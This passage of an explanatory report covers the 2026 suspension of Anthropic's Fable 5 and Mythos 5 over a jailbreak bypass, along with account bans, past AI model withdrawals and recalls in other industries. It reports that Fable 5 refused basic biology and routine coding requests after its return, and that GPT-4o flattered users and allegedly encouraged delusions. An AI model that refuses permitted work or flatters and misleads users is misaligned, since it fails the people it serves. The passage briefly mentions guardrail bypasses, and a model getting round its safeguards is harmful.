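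CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick confirmed the government's review of the model, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. He gave no test results. Anthropic is the source for the 99 percent figure, the comparison with weaker models and the favorable verdict attributed to the Commerce Department's testers.

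The government seems to have settled for less than it first wanted when it lifted the controls. *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* (Myle) reports that during the suspension the White House demanded that Anthropic block all jailbreaks, which security researchers called technically impossible. The June 30 post describes a fix for one technique and repeats that complete resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model.

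### Customers during the suspension and after it

Willison's request returned an error with an instruction to use Opus 4.8. The service did not switch him automatically, so programs that requested Fable 5 by name would have stopped working until someone changed them or a fallback took over. GitHub's customers could pick another Claude model from a menu. Those who relied on Fable 5 for long autonomous coding jobs lost a model that, in GitHub's tests, had finished equivalent work in fewer steps than Anthropic's earlier models.

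The suspension did limited damage because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. On GitHub's business plans, it was also off until an administrator enabled it. Few companies are likely to have rebuilt important systems around it. Even so, the British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it, according to Nolan. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) calls the shutdown commercially costly but gives no figure. Businesses would find it much harder to keep operating normally if they lost a model they had used for a year.

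Defenders probably lost more from the withdrawal of Mythos 5. Anthropic describes the model as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and the company's partners used it to repair software. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic and asking the government to lift the restrictions. Partners outside the United States waited longer than the approved American ones, because Anthropic was still negotiating their access on June 30.

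Service on cloud platforms came back unevenly. On July 1, a developer at the Japanese company Classmethod tried several ways of reaching Fable 5 through Amazon's Bedrock service. A request routed through American data centers succeeded, but requests through a global route and a separate Anthropic-compatible address failed (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). The developer hadn't tested that address before the suspension, so the error there may have been unrelated to the suspension. GitHub announced the same day that Fable 5 was back in Copilot, in a post copied by traeai (2026). The newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* says only that access on Google's and Microsoft's platforms followed soon after.

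According to the same article, some users complained within days of the model's return that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding requests would go to Opus 4.8 and said it would try to reduce the errors. Customers therefore had reason to retest in July any application that had worked on June 11.

The order also changed how people outside the United States saw their dependence on American models. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that those who control infrastructure can unplug it for others. A US official told Axios that any future model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration before release. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners.

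### Whether the suspension prevented harm

On June 12 Anthropic said it had received no report of a jailbreak leading to a harmful result. That is weak evidence of safety, since an attacker who had used the bypass would not have reported it. Better evidence may exist, because Anthropic kept Fable 5's prompts and answers for up to 30 days and could have searched them for earlier uses of Amazon's technique. Its June 30 post does not say how many such uses there were.

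If Anthropic is right about the bypass, the suspension prevented very little misuse through that route, because attackers could get the same help from several other models, and it hurt defenders for almost no benefit. If the NSA was right that users could remove the guardrails more generally, the suspension may have kept an exceptionally capable hacking tool from attackers for 19 days while Anthropic built a better defense. A third possibility is that attackers could steal access to Mythos 5, which the new classifier on Fable 5 would not prevent.

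Nobody outside could use Fable 5 during those 19 days, so the absence of a known attack in that time doesn't help to choose between these accounts. Evaluators could test them directly by applying Amazon's technique to the original version of Fable 5, on targets too hard for Opus 4.8, and comparing the results with those of Mythos 5. If Fable 5 failed where Mythos 5 succeeded, the bypass was as minor as Anthropic claims, but if it came close to matching Mythos 5, officials had good reason to want it offline that Friday.

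## The record of account bans, removed features and withdrawn models

The US government ordered a company to suspend an AI model in June 2026. Such orders are rare, but providers ban accounts every day. Anthropic publishes its ban totals on its Transparency Hub. Between July and December 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has no comparable public table, according to *Public Data. Public Sources*, a web page by No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost accounts.

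### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic updates its figures about every six months. Its February 2025 update covered late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), and its August update covered the following half-year (Anthropic, 2025). In July 2026 it reported 11.4 million bans for January to June, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026).

The appeal figures for that last period are less certain because they come from IT之家's *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (2026), a repost of a WeChat article that is openly hostile to Anthropic. The article attributes the figures to Anthropic's July report.

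| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 (secondhand) | 42,000 (secondhand) | 10.6% | 0.37% |

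If the secondhand figures are right, there were about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in early 2026, much as in the half-year before, but appeals succeeded three times as often. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them, but the totals don't show which.

The eightfold rise in bans is also hard to interpret. In 2025 Anthropic described the bans as a response to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026 it also listed violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported regions. Some of the newly banned users may therefore have been banned for using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, rather than for anything more dangerous. Others may have created accounts in bulk. IT之家 notes that Anthropic has not published a full breakdown of the reasons.

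### Why neither ratio is an error rate

The figures for late 2025 do not show that Anthropic made a mistake in either 3.3 percent or 0.12 percent of bans.

The 3.3 percent covers only people who appealed, and they differ from those who didn't. A spammer with hundreds of accounts has little reason to appeal one ban, which would leave mistaken bans overrepresented among appeals. But a paying customer who did break the rules loses nothing by appealing, which would leave mistaken bans underrepresented. The figure also depends on how often reviewers uphold a mistaken ban.

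The 0.12 percent counts everyone who didn't appeal as rightly banned. Many wrongly banned people probably open an account with another company instead of filling in a form. If every reversal corrects a real mistake, 0.12 percent is the lowest the error rate could be, and the true rate is

e = r ÷ (a × w)

Here r is the share of bans that reviewers reverse, a is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and w is the share of those appeals that reviewers get right. r can be calculated from figures Anthropic publishes, but nobody outside the company knows a or w. If a fifth of wrongly banned users appealed and reviewers recognized half of the valid appeals, the error rate for late 2025 would be about 1.2 percent, or 17,000 accounts. If only a twentieth appealed, it would be 4.7 percent, or 68,000 accounts. Under the first set of assumptions, there would be 420,000 mistaken bans for early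 2026.

Accounts created in bulk distort the ratio further. If nine in ten of the accounts banned in early 2026 were created in bulk, the other 1.14 million would have belonged to ordinary users, and 42,000 reversals would be 3.7 percent of those. An ordinary user's chance of a mistaken ban could thus be many times higher than the overall ratio suggests.

Anthropic could measure the error rate directly by having people outside the enforcement team review a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed. A few thousand cases would be enough for a useful estimate.

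Users' reports illustrate the harm a mistaken ban can do, though they can't show how common mistakes are. IT之家 describes a developer who said Anthropic disabled his paid account on October 3 without warning and rejected his appeal without citing a specific rule. Another developer wrote that his team lost access to more than a dozen projects on a Monday morning, along with two weeks of work. A third user reported being banned 15 minutes after registering, before sending any messages. These reports give only the users' side, and some users may have left out what they did.

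The identity checks in Anthropic's privacy policy took effect on July 8, 2026. NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data* reports that the company wants to use them to give people whose accounts look fraudulent a way to appeal, instead of banning them outright. If this works, it should reduce mistaken bans among people willing to hand over the documents. It could also lower the number of bans even if users' behavior stays the same, which would make ban counts from before and after the change harder to compare.

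### Rule-breakers who keep their access

Ban totals also leave out users the provider hasn't caught. Anthropic's documents for its planned stock market listing give a rare indication of how many there are. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026), citing the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that 5 to 7 percent of the company's revenue from January to September 2026, or $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion, came from users who broke its access rules. The violations include reselling Claude without permission and using it in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, such as Russia.

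Anthropic explained that it needs time to identify these users and keeps receiving their payments until it blocks them. The revenue is therefore a rough measure of use before blocking, at least by paying customers. It is a poor measure of danger, because a student in Moscow who uses Claude for homework counts as a violator, while the figure excludes an American who uses a properly registered account for fraud.

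Anthropic banned over 11 million accounts in the first six months of this period but still earned a noticeable share of its revenue from people it meant to exclude. This is probably partly because banned users can open another account or buy access from a reseller. The number of bans may also count the same person several times. According to Sostav, Anthropic tightened its checks in August and September and blocked many Russian accounts in October. Later figures could show whether stricter checks reduce the share of revenue from excluded users.

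### Withdrawals of features and models

Companies have also withdrawn features and whole models for safety reasons. The companies themselves chose the scope of the five withdrawals below, whereas a government order led to the June 2026 suspension.

| Case | Trigger | What the company cut | Time to withdrawal | Who kept access | What returned or replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft, March 2016 | Users got the chatbot to post racist messages | The whole chatbot | 16 hours after launch | Nobody | It came back by accident a week later, and Microsoft took it down again |
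| Galactica, Meta, November 2022 | Convincing but false scientific text | The public demonstration | 3 days after launch | Anyone with the published weights | The demonstration did not return |
| GPT-4o update, OpenAI, April 2025 | Excessive flattery of users | One version of the model | Rollback began 3 days after full release and took about a day | Everyone, on the earlier version | The earlier version |
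| Character.AI, November 2025 | Lawsuits and official concern over harm to teenagers | Open-ended chat for under-18s | 27 days after the announcement, 13 months after the first lawsuit over a teenager's death | Adults | A feature for making guided stories |
| Grok on X, January 2026 | Sexualized edits of photographs of real people, including children | Image requests by free users, then edits showing real people in revealing clothing | About two to three weeks after the edits spread | Paying users at first, and users of the separate Grok app | Other kinds of image editing stayed available |

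In most of these cases, the company spent more time noticing the problem and deciding how to respond than carrying out the withdrawal. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on April 25, decided by April 27 that the model was misbehaving, and adjusted the model's written instructions that night. It began the full rollback the next day. The rollback took about one of the four days of exposure, and OpenAI said it needed that day to keep the service stable.

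Character.AI lets people hold long conversations with invented characters. It could not cut off minors immediately because it had relied largely on the ages that users gave when they signed up. It therefore had to introduce age checks along with the ban, and in the meantime it limited minors to two hours of chat a day. Anthropic had only hours to sort its users by nationality in June 2026, whereas Character.AI had a month to prepare. That month let adults keep their access, but it also exposed the teenagers the company wanted to protect for another month.

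The Galactica and Grok withdrawals left other ways to get the same capability. Meta took down the website where anyone could try Galactica, but researchers could still download the weights. On January 9, X limited image generation in Grok's replies on the platform to paying subscribers. A spokesperson for the British prime minister objected that this turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. On January 14, X applied a narrower block to all users, but journalists could still get the blocked edits from Grok's separate app.

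### Withdrawals and refusals that go unrecorded

All five cases became public because users noticed a failure and complained. Providers also withdraw access without telling users. Two days after the release of Fable 5, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users when their* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Anthropic would start notifying people when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. Without such a notice, a user who got a poor answer could not have known that a weaker model had written it.

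A model's scheduled retirement can be just as hard to notice. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google set December 1, 2026 as the date it would start automatically sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models. Customers' programs keep running, but the answers, speed and cost can change. If a provider removed an unsafe model this way, outsiders might never learn about the problem. A company that cuts off a single business customer has even less reason to announce it, and the customer may not want it made public either.

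Decisions not to withdraw are even harder to find. OpenAI disclosed a related decision after the GPT-4o rollback. Some expert testers had felt the update's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because its automated tests and trials with users looked good. The public learned of the warning only because the release went wrong. When a company keeps a product running despite a similar warning and nothing visible happens, nobody outside the company hears about it.

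These gaps make providers' practice look better than it is. If providers withdrew access after only half of the serious flaws they found, a list of withdrawals would not show it. The list also overrepresents famous products and embarrassing failures such as offensive messages, which anyone can photograph. A model that helped a few people with fraud would attract much less attention. The table can therefore show how withdrawals work once a company decides on them, but not how often companies withdraw access when they should.

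### GPT-4o and the people who relied on it

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, for commercial reasons, removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT the same day without warning. Users protested immediately, and OpenAI discovered how much some of them depended on GPT-4o. Some had built their work around how it behaved, while others described it as a friend and said its replacement felt cold.

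Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and within a week the company put it back on their model menu. Altman acknowledged that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake, and he promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

OpenAI said GPT-5 was the better model, so a loss of capability alone can't explain the protest. Users wanted a particular tone and predictable behavior, and the tests a provider uses to choose a fallback measure neither. A provider that withdraws an unsafe model can expect the same reaction even if the replacement is more capable.

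On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, effective February 13, and reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but this time the company kept to its date. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.1 percent of that is about 800,000 people, though the number on any one day would have been smaller.

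The two removals differed in several ways that could explain the outcome. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of the second, and by then most users had moved to newer models and OpenAI had added settings for adjusting those models' conversational style. Free users had also lost GPT-4o months earlier, so the second removal affected fewer people. Business customers who use the API had more time to switch, and TecAdmin lists January 14, 2027 as the retirement date for the remaining GPT-4o versions there.

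Users' attachment to a model can also be a reason to withdraw it. In November 2025 several families and users sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged suicide or delusions in people who talked to it at length. If those claims are right, some of the users most upset by losing the model may also have been the ones it put most at risk. The number of complaints would then be a poor basis for deciding whether to restore access, because many could come from these users. An abrupt cutoff could also harm them, which is an argument for warning them and offering human support before withdrawing the model.

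### Whether dependence makes withdrawal harder

The timing of these cases fits O'Brien and colleagues' argument that companies find it harder to withdraw a model as more people rely on it. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI acted without notice against Tay, Galactica and the April 2025 update, none of which had been fully public for more than three days. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o without notice after nearly 15 months of use, it had to reverse the decision.

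Companies allow much more time for products that customers have built on. Character.AI, whose chat had been open for about three years, gave minors almost a month's notice. OpenAI usually gives API customers six months. On June 11, 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-5 and o3 in the API on December 11, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Customers' fine-tuned versions stop working on the same day. Some customers still face higher costs, because the recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini is four times as expensive for input.

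There is another explanation for the pattern. Users tend to find obvious flaws within days of a launch, so most urgent withdrawals would involve new products even if dependence made no difference. The long notice periods also come mainly from planned retirements, where nobody is in danger, so the company has no reason to hurry. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which a provider discovered an urgent danger in a model that businesses had used for a year or more, and none of the cases here fits. Character.AI comes closest. It took 13 months from the first lawsuit over a teenager's death to end the chats.

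The ease of withdrawing a model seems to depend less on how many people use it than on how good the fallback is. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users in April 2025, yet OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days because the previous version was ready and people were used to it. In August the company offered a replacement that many users didn't want, and it had to back down. A provider can therefore make later withdrawals easier by keeping the previous version working for a while after each update, provided that version doesn't share the flaw.

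If dependence does prevent withdrawals, the clearest examples would be models that a company considered withdrawing but kept in service. The record doesn't include those cases, so it probably understates the effect.

### OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor

A provider can use the same controls against a business rival. Cursor is a popular tool for writing software with AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12, and it refused to provide new models in the meantime.

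OpenAI gave its reasons in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. It could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX. OpenAI also said it had a greater responsibility to ensure proper use of Astra, its more capable forthcoming model. Its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel only within a limited time after a change of owner.

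Some of this concerns safety, since a company that ignores contract terms might also ignore limits on dangerous uses. But OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days, the longest notice its contract allowed, so it probably did not consider the situation an emergency. The withdrawal also left a large gap by design, because developers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by entering their own API keys, and the models' answers would still have appeared in an editor that SpaceX owned. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) does list several features that would not have worked that way, including autocomplete and background agents.

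OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells a competing coding tool, Codex. The research firm IDC judged in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, wrote that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic, so most users already had a working substitute.

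European law offered Cursor's customers little help, because the EU's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider but not those whose provider withdraws its service (The Next Web, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026).

OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On November 12 it extended that access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, so its users have access to more than OpenAI had planned to withdraw.

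OpenAI says the deal contains stronger protections governing the use of its models and their outputs, but it hasn't explained what they are. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the companies disclosed no financial terms. If the protections prevent the misuse OpenAI feared, the notice served a safety purpose and led to a fix that caused developers little disruption. The notice may equally have been a way to get better terms from a rival. Clubic relays speculation from the technology site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell it computing power, but nothing confirms either motive.

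Customers could judge such a notice better if the provider had to name the risk behind it and say what evidence would lead it to restore access. OpenAI named a risk in August but gave no condition for restoring access, so when it changed its mind in December, developers could not check whether the risk had gone away.

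## What product recalls and emergency suspensions in other industries show

For decades, carmakers, drug companies and airlines have had to withdraw dangerous products, and some of their regulators publish figures on the results. A recall has to reach goods that buyers already have, such as cars with faulty airbags, while a suspension stops an ongoing activity, such as an airline's flights or trading on a stock exchange.

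Withdrawing open weights resembles a recall, while cutting off a hosted model resembles a suspension. Cars that receive software over the internet fall in between, because the owner keeps the car but the manufacturer can change how it behaves. A model that a company installs on a customer's servers and can still update also falls in between.

### The three classes of recall

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, medical devices and most food. It sorts recalls into three classes by danger, which FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* sets out:

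| Class | Danger from using the product | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of death or serious harm to health | Botulinum toxin in canned food |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | A weak dose of a drug for a minor condition |
| III | Harm to health is unlikely | A small defect in a container |

The Department of Agriculture also uses three classes but defines them separately, as the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Food Recall Classes* explains. A company can start a recall on its own, the FDA can request one, or the FDA can order one where a statute gives it that power. The FDA uses the term "market withdrawal" when the violation is minor and would not lead to legal action.

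A company needs a recall strategy because the recall's class does not determine how to carry it out. Under FDA rules (2016), the strategy covers how far down the supply chain the recall goes, whether to warn the public, and how thoroughly to check that the recall worked. An AI provider needs a similar plan, including a test for any access that remains after revocation.

The FDA usually assigns a recall's severity class after the company has begun the recall, so a dispute over the class doesn't keep the product on the shelves. By contrast, in Anthropic's proposal for severe jailbreaks, the company promises mitigation only after it has confirmed the severity. Acting before assessing severity reduces the time people are exposed to a hazard, but companies will sometimes recall products that turn out to be nearly harmless.

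### How many recalled cars get repaired

The best figures on recalls come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. It calculates a completion rate for each recall:

completion rate = vehicles fixed ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers 3,297 recalls from 2010 to 2022, involving 336 million vehicles. By the fifth quarterly report after free repairs became available, more than a year later, the major manufacturers had fixed 61 percent of the vehicles they recalled. The rate was lowest for recalls issued in 2015, at 52 percent, and highest for those issued in 2022, at 69 percent.

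The rate varies greatly with the age of the vehicles and the wait for a remedy:

| Kind of recall | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| Oldest vehicle up to 3 years old | 84% |
| Oldest vehicle 4 to 9 years old | 63% |
| Oldest vehicle 10 years old or more | 34% |
| Remedy available within 60 days of the defect report | About 67% |
| Remedy available only after a year | About 45% |

The figures by age cover recalls from 2018 to 2022, and the figures by delay cover 2010 to 2022. Owners of newer cars tend to return to the dealer for servicing, and the dealer has their contact details. Older cars have often changed hands. Delay may matter because owners who ask for a repair and can't get one lose interest, but delayed recalls may also differ in other ways. The largest recall of the period, of airbags made by the Japanese company Takata, involved both old cars and a shortage of parts.

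NHTSA's statistical model uses only the age of the oldest vehicle, the manufacturer and the delay. It predicts the completion rate to within 10 percentage points for 61 percent of recalls, so much of the variation has other causes. NHTSA also can't verify the manufacturers' counts.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found from published research and interviews that owners are more likely to get a recalled car repaired if the repair is convenient, if they know about the recall and if they think the defect is dangerous (*Vehicle Safety*, 2024). Federal law doesn't require individual owners to get the repair, so they can ignore a recall, much as many browsers accepted web certificates that had been revoked.

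The Takata recall shows how much effort it takes to overcome these obstacles. The airbags could explode and spray metal at occupants, and in the United States they killed 27 people and injured more than 400. NHTSA reports that by the fifth quarter Mercedes-Benz had fixed only 12 percent of the vehicles in its Takata recalls, compared with 70 percent in its other recalls. Manufacturers then contacted owners at least monthly, used pictures to stress the danger, and offered towing, loaner cars and repairs at home. By January 2024, the affected manufacturers had fixed almost 80 percent, according to the GAO.

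A developer that asked people to delete a dangerous open model should expect a much lower rate than 61 percent. Car owners have a reason to cooperate, since the defect could kill them and the repair is free. Someone who uses a model for fraud benefits from keeping it, and most of the harm falls on other people. The developer also has no record of who has a copy, whereas states keep registers of vehicle owners.

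### Recalls by software update

Owners have very little to do when a manufacturer can fix a car over the internet. On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Tesla acknowledged that the system's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) tracks the update through the 2,031,220 affected cars:

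| End of quarter | Cars fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% |
| March 2025 | 1,998,849 | 98.4% |
| December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

The figure for March 2025 comes from the fifth quarterly report, so it is comparable with the 61 percent average for all major manufacturers. A second Tesla recall, for software that might not detect an open hood, had reached 99.3 percent by mid-2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026). Age may explain some of the difference, because most Teslas on the road were fairly new, but even recalls limited to cars up to three years old averaged only 84 percent.

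Delivering the update quickly didn't make up for the delay in starting the recall. NHTSA opened its investigation on August 13, 2021, after eleven incidents involving parked emergency vehicles, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*. Tesla filed the recall 28 months later, and the update then reached nine in ten cars in less than four months.

The update also may not have solved the problem. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 because updated cars were still crashing (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). The agency counted 20 such crashes in its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). When testers blocked the driver-facing camera, they found no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began. Owners had to switch on one part of the remedy themselves and could switch it off, even while driving. Crashes after an update don't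 prove that it failed, since it may have prevented others, but the 98.8 percent completion rate measures only how many cars installed it.

Tesla's remedy also suspended Autopilot for one week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. The suspension came after three or five forced shutdowns of the system, depending on whether the car had a camera. Tesla therefore changed the software for everyone and suspended a feature for individual drivers, much as an AI provider might add a filter for all users and ban the worst abusers.

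The closest vehicle equivalent of a hosted model is a robotaxi run by Waymo, which owns its whole fleet. In 2025, its driverless cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove past it while the bus's lights were still flashing. *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (Khanna, 2025) reports that Waymo had updated every affected vehicle by November 17. Waymo filed the recall on December 10, after the updates were complete, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

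Waymo's update reached every car, but that did not show whether the fix worked. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 school bus passing violations, including five after Waymo assured it on November 5 that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school, but the company refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon* reports that NHTSA later opened an inquiry into the fix and found that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. A count of incidents doesn't show whether violations became rarer per mile, but the pause the district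 requested would have protected the children even if the software was faulty.

Waymo was more cautious when its cars had trouble with construction zones on freeways. It restricted freeway driving until it could find and fix the causes, and decided on a recall on June 8, 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). Passengers may have had slower trips, but their safety didn't depend on the first repair being right. In another case, Waymo cars could slow down for a flooded lane but fail to stop. The whole affected fleet had an interim remedy by the time of the recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

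Recall law still matters when a company can update every vehicle itself, because the company must file a public description of the defect and the remedy. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked why the company had released two related safety updates outside the recall. AI developers can fix more flaws without disclosing them. The reporting duties in California and New York cover serious incidents, so a developer can correct a lesser flaw in a hosted model without leaving any public record.

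### The slow detection of Vioxx's dangers

The drug company Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, in the US for more than five years before withdrawing it over the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA approved it in May 1999. In November 2000, researchers published a trial of about 8,000 patients in which 0.4 percent of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial couldn't rule this out because it had no placebo group. The FDA added information about the risk to the label in April 2002 but left the drug on sale.

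A placebo-controlled trial provided stronger evidence in September 2004. Researchers were testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Among those taking the drug, 46 patients had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 in a placebo group of nearly the same size. Merck announced a worldwide withdrawal on September 30, about a week after learning of the result. Around two million people were taking Vioxx at the time. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

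Doctors could hardly have detected the danger from their own patients. In the 2004 trial, there were 1.50 events for every 100 patients treated for a year with Vioxx, compared with 0.78 for a placebo. A doctor with 100 such patients would have expected one or two events a year instead of about one. That difference would have been even harder to notice because heart attacks are common among older people.

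Some harms from AI could be equally hard to detect. If long conversations with a chatbot slightly increase the risk of a mental health crisis, each case may look like one that would have happened anyway. User reports would then be a poor trigger for withdrawal. A provider would need to compare similar groups of users, for example by giving a random half of them a new version and tracking both halves. Such a trial could still miss the harm if it were too small or too short. In the Vioxx trial, the difference became clear only after patients had taken the drug for 18 months.

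Bringing back a withdrawn product can be as contested as withdrawing it. In February 2005 an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that Merck could sell Vioxx again, but Merck never resumed sales.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, led regulators to ground it. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered the plane grounded on March 13, three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first.

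The FAA had already issued an emergency directive on November 7, 2018, about the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, MCAS. According to Business Jet Traveler, a faulty sensor reading could cause MCAS to force the plane into a dive. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In an internal analysis that December, which a congressional committee published a year later, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the design.

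Even after the second crash, the United States was slow to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. More than 40 countries banned the plane first, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*. Their regulators had decided that two similar crashes were enough. The FAA said just a day before its order that it had no basis for one, as The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) recounts. It changed its position after new evidence from the wreckage and more precise satellite tracking showed similarities between the crashes. In *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the FAA gave only the "possibility of a shared cause" as its reason.

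Under the FAA's order, planes in the air could continue to their next planned landing but could not take off again. Airlines could get permits to fly empty planes to storage or for repairs and tests. The order took effect immediately. The FAA did not have to hold a hearing first, but the affected companies and anyone else with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal court to review the order.

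The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a kind of case missing from the AI record, because the danger emerged after customers had depended on the product for almost two years. This dependence may have contributed to the FAA's hesitation, though the agency attributed it to a lack of evidence. The FAA still stopped the flights, even though hundreds took place in the United States every day. Boeing, which in January 2020 estimated its costs at more than $18 billion, publicly supported the decision. Airlines could cover part of their schedule with older aircraft.

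The FAA cleared the plane to return to service on November 18, 2020, after a 20-month review. Boeing had to change MCAS so that it compared two sensors instead of relying on one, activated only once for each problem, and never overpowered the pilot. Before carrying passengers again, airlines had to install the software, separate some of the wiring, retrain pilots and test-fly each plane. The FAA also inspected newly built planes itself instead of leaving that to Boeing. By comparison, Anthropic restored Fable 5 after 19 days. Developers can retrain a filter much faster than engineers can redesign and test flight controls, so the shorter time alone doesn't show that the AI review was careless.

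### Stock-market circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have automatic rules, called circuit breakers, that halt trading when prices fall too far. US regulators introduced them after the crash of October 1987, when the main share index lost almost 23 percent in one day. The current rules depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | Effect on trading |
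|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute pause, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Another 15-minute pause, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Individual shares have separate price limits. When a share reaches its limit, trading in that share alone normally pauses for five minutes, so the exchanges can contain trouble in one company without closing the whole market.

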